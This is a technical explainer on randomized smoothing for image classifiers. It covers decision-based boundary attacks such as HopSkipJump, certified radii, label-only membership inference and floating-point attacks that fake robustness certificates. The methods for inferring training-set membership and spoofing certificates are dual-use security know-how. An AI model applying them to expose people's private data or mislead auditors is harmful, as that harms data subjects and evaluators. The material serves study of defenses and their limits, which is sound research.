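# Randomized smoothing against boundary-distance attacks, and its limits as a privacy mechanism

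## What are smoothed classifiers and boundary-distance attacks?

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a neural network that takes a photograph and returns "cat" or "truck". With smoothing, the operator makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through the network and returns the most common label. Researchers developed the method as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Some of these attacks require only the classifier's labels. The attacker queries the classifier repeatedly to find where the label changes, and the distance from the input to that point can also reveal something about the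 classifier's training data.

### Labels and boundaries

Suppose a classifier takes a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and returns label A when x₂ is below 1 and label B otherwise. On a plot of all possible inputs, the decision boundary is the horizontal line at height 1, which separates the A region from the B region. The point (0, 0) has label A, and the smallest move that changes its label is one unit straight up, so its boundary distance is 1. Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to all coordinates. Images work the same way but have more coordinates. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size in ImageNet experiments, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the boundary is a curved surface in that space.

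Most networks compute a confidence score for every class and pick the class with the highest score. An operator may publish the scores or return only the hard label, which is the name of the winning class. Hard labels don't reveal how far a point is from the boundary. In the example, (0, 0.99) and (0, −50) are both labeled A, though the first is 0.01 units from the boundary and the second is 51 units away. To find the distance, an attacker has to query many points and see where the label changes.

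### One model, four classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier f, and define from it a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale, drawn independently for each coordinate of the input. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that g is deterministic, despite the word "randomized". The probabilities in its definition depend only on f, x and σ, so the most probable label is the same every time.

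Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly when f is a large neural network, so in practice the operator draws n noisy copies of the input, runs each through f and takes a majority vote. This voted classifier approximates g, but it draws fresh noise for every query, so it can give different answers to the same query. The single-draw classifier, a variant that needs less computation, adds noise once and returns the label f gives that copy. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) groups it with other "probabilistic classifiers", which draw a new random answer for each query.

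The differences appear near a boundary. Take the point (0, 0.87) in the two-dimensional example and set σ to 1. A noisy copy keeps label A if the noise raises the second coordinate by less than 0.13, which happens in 55% of draws. The number of A votes among n copies follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin with a 55% chance of heads. The vote returns A when more than half the copies are labeled A.

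| Classifier | Treatment of a query | How often it returns A at this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | no noise | always |
| Single-draw | one noisy copy | 55% |
| Voted, n = 11 | majority of 11 noisy copies | 63% |
| Voted, n = 101 | majority of 101 noisy copies | 84% |
| Voted, n = 1,001 | majority of 1,001 noisy copies | 99.9% |
| Smoothed | ideal limit of infinitely many copies | always |

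Farther from the boundary, the single-draw and voted classifiers differ less. At (0, −2), three units below the boundary, even the single-draw classifier returns A 99.9% of the time. Exactly on the boundary of g, each copy is equally likely to get either label, and so is the vote, however large n becomes. The voted classifier's randomness is concentrated in a band around the boundary, which gets narrower as n grows but never disappears.

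In this example, the base classifier f and the smoothed classifier g agree everywhere because the boundary is straight. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives back the same classifier. f and g can disagree where the boundary curves.

Some voted classifiers can also abstain. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues does so unless the leading label wins by a margin that chance would rarely produce. On ImageNet, with σ at 0.25 and a 0.1% limit on wrong answers, it abstained on 12% of test images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. At the point in the table, a typical vote of 101 copies splits about 56 to 45, so such a rule would abstain nearly every time.

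A claim that holds for one of these classifiers may not hold for another. The certified radius, the best-known result on smoothing, is a proven lower bound on the boundary distance of g, but an attacker can only query a voted or single-draw classifier.

### Searching for the boundary with labels alone

Attacks on classifiers differ in what the attacker can observe. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights. A score-based attacker receives confidence scores, and a decision-based attacker receives only hard labels. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition of a decision-based attack, in which each query returns the top label and the attacker has a fixed query budget and no access to the architecture, parameters, scores or training data. The attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted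 attack). In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the point x′ nearest to the original input x* that the classifier labels differently. The distance from x* to x′ is called the boundary distance of x*.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) began this line of work by introducing the Boundary Attack. The attack starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong, such as an image of pure noise, and moves along the boundary toward the original image. At each step it tries a random sideways move combined with a small move toward the original, and keeps the new point only if the label is still wrong. The perturbations it found were about as small as those of attacks with full access to the network, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.

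Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, attributed part of this waste to the rejected moves. A move that lands on the wrong side of the boundary also provides information, and their algorithm, HopSkipJump, uses it. An untargeted attack begins by blending the original image with more and more random noise until the label changes. It then repeats a cycle of three operations.

1. **Binary search to the boundary.** The algorithm has one point with the original label and one with a wrong label. It queries the midpoint of the segment between them, keeps the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeats. It stops when the remaining piece is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the segment, where d is the number of dimensions, and returns the end that has the wrong label. For an ImageNet photograph this takes 26 queries.

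2. **Estimating the normal direction.** The normal is the direction that crosses the boundary at a right angle. The algorithm queries random points on a tiny sphere around the boundary point, 100 of them in the first round and 100√t in round t. A probe that gets a wrong label counts with the direction in which it lies, and a probe that gets the original label counts with the opposite direction. In the average, the components along the boundary tend to cancel and the components across it add up, so the result points into the wrong-label region. Chen and colleagues prove that this average points in the right direction, in expectation, as the sphere shrinks to nothing. Since the binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, one label usually outnumbers the other among the probes, and the algorithm subtracts the mean label to reduce the resulting error.

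3. **A step along the normal.** The algorithm moves from the boundary point into the wrong-label region. The length of the step is the current distance to the original divided by √t. If the new point does not have a wrong label, the algorithm halves the step and tries again. From there it starts the next binary search, back toward the original input.

We can see why the cycle shortens the distance in the two-dimensional classifier. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), with a true boundary distance of 1, and the first binary search ends at (3, 1), which is 3.16 away. If the normal estimate is exact, the step leads straight up to (3, 4.16). The line from there back to the original is steeper, so it crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), only 1.23 away. The next two rounds reduce the distance to 1.07 and 1.03.

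Researchers score this kind of attack by the median size of the perturbation after a fixed number of queries, or by the share of inputs for which the perturbation is smaller than a chosen size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, Chen and colleagues report a median of 0.56 for HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries to a residual network, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.13 and 0.27. Many later attacks are faster, and some, such as RayS, don't estimate the normal, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that still estimates the normal from the labels of random neighbors, but draws them in a compressed representation of the image instead of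 among the pixels.

### When the same query gets two answers

HopSkipJump relies on a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same query. The base classifier does this, and the ideal smoothed classifier would too. The single-draw and voted classifiers can give different answers when a query is repeated, and this inconsistency affects some operations in the cycle more than others.

Binary search is the most fragile operation because each answer rules out half of the remaining segment and the algorithm never rechecks it. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits, the search takes 15 queries at the default precision. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, more than half of all searches would include at least one wrong answer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried HopSkipJump on MNIST with 5% of the labels changed at random, and the median perturbation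 it found grew from 0.006 to 0.022. Random flips differ from smoothing because they occur everywhere, while a voted classifier's answers are unpredictable mainly near its boundary. But a binary search makes its last queries near the boundary. The test in the third operation, where a single label decides whether to halve the step, has the same weakness.

The normal estimate tolerates more wrong labels because it averages a hundred labels or more. Scattered errors weaken the signal, but the attacker can make up for them with extra probes. However, the binary search must end close to the boundary. If it stops too far away, all the probes return the same label and their average gives no usable direction. Maho and colleagues saw HopSkipJump crash on voted classifiers for this reason. Chen and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem on a defense that takes a majority vote over random points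 in a cube around the input. The attack became unstable, so they ended the binary search sooner, at 0.01 of the segment.

### Two uses for the same search

The search ends at an image close to the original that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can use this image to cause an error, or use only its distance from the original to infer private information.

Noise need not hinder both attackers equally. If smoothing moved the boundary away from every input by the same amount, causing an error would take a larger, more visible change, but the inputs would keep their order by distance, which may be all the second attacker needs. But distances are only useful if the search measures them consistently, and HopSkipJump does not do this reliably even without noise. Against a deterministic classifier, it can overestimate the boundary distance but never underestimate it, because every wrong-label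 point it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one. The size of the overestimate depends on where the search starts. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the untargeted version missed the shortest distance on more than half of the samples.

Most of this research studies membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients react to a drug. Someone who has a person's measurements cannot get a diagnosis from the model's predictions, but learning that the person's record was in the training data reveals that the person has cancer. Training records tend to lie farther from the boundary than other records, a pattern that *Membership Leakage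 in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also describes. So the attacker measures a record's distance from the boundary and calls the record a member if the distance exceeds some threshold.

### Measuring what a membership attack achieves

Any such attack has to beat a baseline that costs one query. The gap attack, which goes back to Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, calls a record a member if and only if the model classifies it correctly. Its true positive rate, the share of members that it calls members, equals the model's accuracy on its training data. Its false positive rate, the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members, equals the model's accuracy on new data, or test accuracy. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, on which guessing scores 50%. For the gap attack it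 comes to

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

A model that classifies all of its training records and 80% of new ones correctly thus gives the gap attack a success rate of 60%. By the same formula, the attack succeeds more often the more a model overfits, meaning the more its accuracy on training records exceeds its accuracy on new ones. Yeom and colleagues prove that the difference between the attack's true and false positive rates equals the model's generalization error, which is the average gap between its error on new data and on training data.

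In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that an average success rate is the wrong measure of privacy risk. They compare two hypothetical attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time. The first exposes a known 0.1% of people, whom it identifies with certainty, and guesses about everyone else. The second has the same 50.05% chance of being right about any person, so it exposes no one.

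Attacks that produce a score, such as a boundary distance, allow finer measures because the attacker can raise the threshold to label fewer people as members with more confidence. The AUC, or area under the curve, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. However, it gives weight to thresholds that no practical attacker would use, where the attack would wrongly label half or more of all non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds when it may wrongly label, say, one non-member in a thousand.

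The choice of measure can change whether an attack appears to work. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that looks for records on which the model has an unusually small error. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, its success rate was 60%, but it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The gap attack also fails by this standard, because it would wrongly label 92% of non-members as members against the same network and has no threshold that could be adjusted to lower that rate. Recent work has largely followed the advice; *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, treats the AUC as supplementary. *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to reach high true positive rates at low false positive rates.

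All these measures describe particular attacks, whereas differential privacy is a guarantee against every attack. It bounds how much one record can change the probabilities of a randomized procedure's outputs. Yeom and colleagues prove that when a model's training is differentially private, the guarantee also limits how much any membership attack can gain. But adding noise to queries after training is a different procedure and needs its own analysis.

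## What does smoothing guarantee about distance to the boundary?

No change to an input smaller than its certified radius R can alter the label that the smoothed classifier g gives it. An operator computes R separately for each input by counting the labels that the base classifier f gives to noisy copies. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to PixelDP, a defense that Lecuyer and colleagues derived from differential privacy. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest one that the label counts alone can support.

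### The theorem

Suppose f labels a noisy copy of x as A with probability pA, and gives no other label with a probability above pB. If pA is the larger of the two, Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns A at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius grows with the noise scale σ and with how much more probable A is than the other classes. At σ = 0.25, probabilities of 60% and 10% give a radius of 0.19, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.58.

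With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, note that implementations usually use this shorter form even with many classes, as if one other class received all the remaining probability. The resulting radius is still guaranteed, but it can be smaller than the one from the full formula. In the example with 60% and 10%, R falls from 0.19 to 0.06.

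The theorem holds for any base classifier f, whether a network of any size or design or even a random function, as long as its answers don't depend on earlier queries. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this property model-agnostic, or "black-box", meaning that an operator can apply smoothing without modifying the classifier.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The two-class formula comes from the worst case among all classifiers f that label a share pA of the noisy copies of x as A. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead. g still returns A if f labels more than half of these new copies A.

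Many base classifiers have the same pA, because pA fixes the probability of the A region but not its location. The worst one for the defender puts the A region where copies of x are common and copies of x + δ are rare. At any point z, the density of the shifted copies divided by the density of the original ones is a constant times exp(δᵀz/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst A region is therefore a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. It extends in the direction opposite to δ, where the ratio is lowest, and its boundary is placed so that the region holds probability pA. Cohen and colleagues prove this step with a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

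The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so a half-space that holds a share pA must end at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attacker's shift moves the center of the noise closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share of copies labeled A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For the worst-case base classifier with a given pA, the share of noisy copies labeled A stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). Every other base classifier with the same pA keeps at least as large a share, so g returns A throughout the ball of that radius. At σ = 0.25 and pA = 99%, a shift of 0.3 leaves at least 87% of the copies with label A, and a shift of 0.58 may leave only half.

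The same reasoning applies to multiple classes. A perturbation lowers Φ⁻¹ of the leading label's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of any other label's probability by at most the same amount, so the two probabilities cannot meet before ‖δ‖ reaches R. The bound is tight because, for any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same pA and pB for which g changes its label. To certify a larger radius, an operator would need to know more about f than these probabilities.

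The proof covers every point in the ball, including those nobody has tried, so it holds however the attacker searches. Even with unlimited queries to g and access to the network's weights, an attacker can't find a point with a different label closer than R, because none exists. Without such a proof, an operator knows only that particular attacks failed, and researchers later broke many such defenses with stronger attacks. But the theorem offers much less protection against an attacker who wants to measure the boundary distance, because it guarantees only that the distance is at least R and doesn't hide the distance or make it harder to measure precisely.

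### Certifying an input by sampling

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples and accept a small failure probability α, which they set to 0.001. The operator first runs a small batch of noisy copies through f, 100 in their experiments, and picks the most common label as the candidate. The operator then runs a second, independent batch, typically of 100,000 copies, counts those that agree with the candidate, and computes a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α. If the bound is above one half, the operator substitutes it for pA in σΦ⁻¹(pA) and reports the label and the radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The second batch must be new because a label that won the first batch partly by luck would seem more common in that batch than it really is.

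For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and 990 of 1,000 copies agree. The observed share of 99% would give a radius of 0.58, but the lower bound of about 97.6% reduces it to 0.49. If fewer than about 550 copies agree, the bound drops below one half and the operator gets no certificate.

Even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about the true probability p. All n copies agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is the value at which pⁿ equals α, namely α^(1/n). With 1,000 copies this bound is 0.9931, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.62. With 100,000 copies the bound rises to 0.99993, but the radius only to 0.95. A million copies would give a radius of 1.09, and doubling the radius from 0.95 to 1.9 would take more than 500 trillion copies. The number of copies therefore limits the radius the procedure can certify, even for a base classifier that returns A everywhere and has no boundary.

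The cap is easy to see in measurements from *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022). They certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each and 110-layer residual networks from earlier work. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of images that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

| Noise scale σ | Largest possible R | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 | at 2.0 |
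| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 88.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 83.6% | 60.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 70.6% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.81 | 51.6% | 37.8% | 27.8% | 18.2% | 11.0% |

More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognize, so certifying large radii reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off on ImageNet in 2019. With σ at 0.25, they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, which certified 12% and cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. A perturbation of length 1 can change one color value from 0 to 255, or a thousand values by 8 each.

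Certification is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the smoothed label probabilities directly, then calibrating once on held-out data to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. This type of calibration, called conformal, generally assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, which sampling at the input itself does not require. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times the speed.

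The 2019 formula is still the standard. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes its radius as the strongest known for Euclidean distance. The paper ranks smoothing as state of the art alongside Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit how fast the output can change with the input. Some newer methods combine the two.

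### What the radius does not cover

The theorem describes g, but users query a classifier that returns either the majority vote over several noisy copies of the input or the label of a single copy. The derivation gives a weaker guarantee for these classifiers, that each noisy copy of a point at distance r from x gets label A with probability at least Φ((R − r)/σ). If R = 0.62 and σ = 0.25, then at a distance of 0.5 a classifier that uses one copy could return a wrong label 32% of the time, while a majority vote of 101 copies would do so less than once in 10,000 queries. At a distance of 0.6, which is still inside the certified ball, the single-copy classifier could be wrong 47% of the time and the vote 26%.

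A voted classifier that abstains when the vote is close avoids most of these errors. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues returns a label other than g's with probability at most α at any input, including one that an attacker has altered. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the procedure abstain most of the time by finding a perturbation slightly shorter than R at which the leading label has barely more than half the probability. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label keeps a set margin over the others. The procedure can also still return occasional wrong answers. With α at 0.001, an attacker who sends 10,000 queries could receive about ten.

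The certificate also gives no information about points beyond R, where the label may change just past R or never. Cohen and colleagues show how far R can fall below the true boundary distance, using a classifier whose input is a single number. Let f return B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else, and let σ be 1. Noisy copies of the point 0 land outside the band 54% of the time, and copies of any other point do so more often. So g returns A everywhere and its boundary distance is infinite, yet the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1. Widening the band toward ±0.67 makes that radius arbitrarily small. R is therefore a poor substitute for a measurement of boundary distance, since two inputs with the same R may lie at very different distances from the boundary.

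With a linear base classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, but smoothing adds no robustness. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the origin lies one unit below a straight boundary. At σ = 1, its noisy copies keep label A with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and the certified radius is 1. At σ = 0.5, they keep it with probability Φ(2), or 98%, and the radius is 0.5 × 2, again 1. In general, for a classifier that returns the sign of wᵀx + b, σ cancels and the formula gives |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, the distance to the original boundary. An attacker who measured distances on g would therefore get the same values as on f.

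Smoothing can add robustness only where the boundary of f curves, or where the operator has changed f to suit the noise. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the noise vector used by Cohen and colleagues has a typical length of about 97, a hundred times the largest radius they could certify. The noisy copies look very different from ordinary training images, so a network trained only on clean images might mislabel them. They therefore train f on images with noise of the same scale. When a smoothed model is more robust than an ordinary one, some of the difference may come from this training and not from the vote.

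### Small changes to every pixel

All these radii are Euclidean. Much research on adversarial examples instead limits the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm). An attacker who may change every coordinate by ε can move the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Dividing a Euclidean certified radius by √d therefore gives a certified ℓ∞ radius, which is much smaller in high dimensions.

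A 224 by 224 color photograph has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is 388. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, and dividing it by √d gives 0.0025 per coordinate on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about six tenths of one step on the usual scale of 256 intensity levels, so the certificate does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one step. Researchers commonly study changes of 8 or 16 steps. To certify 8 steps this way, an operator would need a Euclidean radius of 12.2, which requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white.

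Three groups showed in 2020 that better noise cannot fix this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently for each coordinate from any symmetric, continuous distribution. They imagined a base classifier that uses only the sum of all coordinates. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, while an attacker who raises every coordinate by ε raises the sum by εd. A change of about σ/√d per coordinate therefore shifts the sum by one standard deviation of the noise. With σ at 0.25 and probabilities of 99% and 1% for the top two labels, their upper bound on the change per coordinate that can be certified for the photograph is 1.2 intensity steps, whatever the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise certifies about 0.4. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the base classifier's accuracy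 depended on the variance of the noise and almost not at all on its shape.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They show that noise that protects every base classifier must have nearly the same distribution before and after the attacker's shift. For a fixed change per pixel, this forces the variance in at least 99% of the pixels to grow in proportion to d, until the noise obscures the image. They conclude that dividing the Euclidean radius by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do.

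Yang and colleagues prove the broadest result, because theirs allows the noise distribution to vary arbitrarily from input to input. Extremely wide noise makes g return the same label everywhere, which is perfectly robust but useless. To exclude this, they require that for any two points at least one unit apart, some base classifier can still tell their noisy copies apart. Under this weak condition, no method that uses only the label probabilities can certify more than a constant times 1/√d per coordinate, or more than a constant in Euclidean distance.

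The Euclidean limit doesn't shrink with dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a bound by Wu and colleagues that contains a factor of 5/√d for Euclidean radii, but that factor multiplies the radius of a ball that holds roughly a share pA of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that radius is near σ√d, so the dimension cancels and leaves a limit of about 5σ.

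Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, since averaging neighboring pixels removes much of it. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without changing the label probabilities, the certified change per pixel stays constant. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, and at σ = 0.12, accuracy on noisy images improved enough with resolution to offset the factor of √d. However, people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that low resolution can't support. Between CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates, and ImageNet, the Euclidean radius at a given σ barely grew, so the certified change per pixel fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

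Getting around the limit requires more information than the label probabilities. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that using how these probabilities change near the input yields larger radii. Yang and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm that computes many additional statistics of the base classifier, which takes about a hundred times as much computation. Kumar and colleagues had hoped that adapting the noise to the input would help, but *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that this approach also suffers in high dimensions.

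### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this difference. The attack moves an image toward the nearest boundary, stops just inside the computed radius, and tries many neighboring floating-point values, looking for one with a different label. It succeeded on 15.8% of the images attacked when used against an ordinary network for MNIST digits, even though an optimization program had produced certificates that should never fail. The attack requires full access to the model, so an attacker who sees only labels could not run it in this form.

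Some of these violations are tiny, in one case in the thirteenth decimal place, and many depend on rounding in the measurement of the perturbation. On random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate was around 50% when ordinary software measured the perturbation, and around 5% when the perturbation had to be proven short enough. Against randomized smoothing on MNIST, the reported success rates were up to 21%, although α, which allows for sampling error but not for rounding, was only 0.1%. Voráček and Hein take the attack as an indication that false certificates exist.

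Reporting a slightly smaller radius may not fix the problem, because rounding errors can accumulate. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that fails even 0.1 inside the computed radius. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. The operator then reports the lower end of the final range. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

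Interval arithmetic protects the calculation of the radius, but Voráček and Hein found a problem at an earlier step, when noise is added to the input. Their example base classifier takes one number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. In floating-point arithmetic it returned 1 on all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, but on 46% of noisy copies of 0. At σ = 0.5, even a cautious version of the procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. That radius includes 0, which is 0.82 away and has a different smoothed label.

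The Neyman–Pearson argument fails here because it relies on overlap between the noisy copies of neighboring inputs, and rounding can destroy that overlap. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, researchers could find a neighbor that differed by at most two intensity steps in any pixel, yet a noisy copy of one image had only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible copy of the other. A base classifier could then tell which image a copy came from and answer accordingly. The researchers built a base classifier this way that gets certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a model to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance.

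To fix this, they round noisy inputs to a fixed grid of values before classification. The program draws these grid values directly, using probabilities computed to high precision, and never adds floating-point noise to the image, so the proof applies to what the computer actually does. The misleading one-number example now gets a radius of 0.6, which is below 0.82. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds, up from 9.82, when the operator reused the same noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds with fresh noise for each. The radii hardly changed for ordinary image networks. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 60.2% to 60.0%.

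## How much does the noise hinder a boundary search?

Smoothing can move the boundary farther from an input, so that even a perfect search ends at a larger perturbation. It can also make the labels near the boundary random, which causes errors in the search. The ideal smoothed classifier g is deterministic, so it can only move the boundary, while voted and single-draw classifiers do both. In experiments published between 2019 and 2023, most of the protection seems to have come from the randomness, which hindered some attacks much less than others.

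### How smoothing moves the boundary

Maho and colleagues relate the shift to the curvature of the base classifier's boundary. Take an input x that f labels 1, at a distance of βσ from the boundary. A formula from reliability engineering approximates the share of its noisy copies that get label 0:

π₀(x) ≈ Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ)

The product runs over the d − 1 directions along the boundary. Each κᵢ is the boundary's curvature in one of these directions, negative where the boundary curves around x and positive where it bends away from x.

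On a flat boundary, every κᵢ is zero and the product is 1, so π₀ reaches one half only at β = 0, and the boundaries of f and g coincide. Where the boundary curves around x, the product exceeds 1, and half the copies can get label 0 while x is still well inside the region that f labels 1. The boundary of g is then closer to the input than the boundary of f. Where the boundary curves away from x, the product is below 1 and the boundary of g is farther from the input than the boundary of f.

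The shift is easy to calculate for a ball. Suppose f returns A inside a ball of radius 50 in the 150,528-dimensional space of ImageNet photographs and B outside it, and let σ be 0.05. In this many dimensions, nearly every noise vector has a length close to σ√d, or 19.4, and is almost perpendicular to any given direction. A noisy copy of a point at distance s from the center therefore lands about √(s² + 19.4²) from the center, which equals 50 when s is 46.1. Smoothing thus shrinks the ball's radius by 3.9, which moves the boundary that much closer to an input at the center and that much farther from an input outside the ball.

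Smoothing therefore makes a search harder in this way only if natural images tend to lie on the outer side of curved boundaries. Maho and colleagues illustrate the favorable case with one photograph and ResNet-50. A white-box attack found a nearby point on the boundary of f, and the line from the photograph through that point crossed the boundary of g about 4.0 beyond it. This is weak evidence about the photograph's distance to the boundary of g, because the nearest point on that boundary may lie in another direction.

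### Attacks on voted classifiers

Because a voted classifier can change its answer near the boundary, Maho and colleagues define an adversarial example of level Pa as a point where the voted classifier disagrees with g's label for the original image with probability at least Pa. The nearest point of level 1/2 lies on the boundary of g. An attacker who wants more certainty has to go beyond it by at least σΦ⁻¹(q), where q is the share of wrong copies that makes the vote wrong with probability Pa. The extra distance is small. For a level of 80% at σ = 0.05, it is at least 0.016 with 11 copies and 0.005 with 101.

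To confirm the level of a point, an attacker would have to send it several times. In their simulation, Maho and colleagues instead accepted a point if a share Pa of its n noisy copies got a wrong label. This avoids the repeated queries but uses individual votes that a real attacker would not receive. When n is large, it is also a stricter test than the definition. If 80% of copies are wrong, for example, a vote of 101 copies is wrong almost every time, not just 80% of the time. The choice seems to have mattered little, because requiring a higher level did not disturb the attacks and made the perturbations only slightly longer.

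The experiment ran three attacks (HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS) on 200 random images from the ImageNet validation set, each with up to 2,000 queries per image. SurFree relies on a geometric approximation of the boundary instead of estimating its normal. The attacks targeted an ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed with σ at 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3%, and at 0.15, which lowered it by 12%. They also targeted a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and smoothed with σ at 0.25, with an accuracy loss of around 12%.

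The attacks found perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. This ratio is a poor measure of protection because the number of copies limits the radii. With 1,000 copies and σ at 0.05, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.12, however far it is from the boundary.

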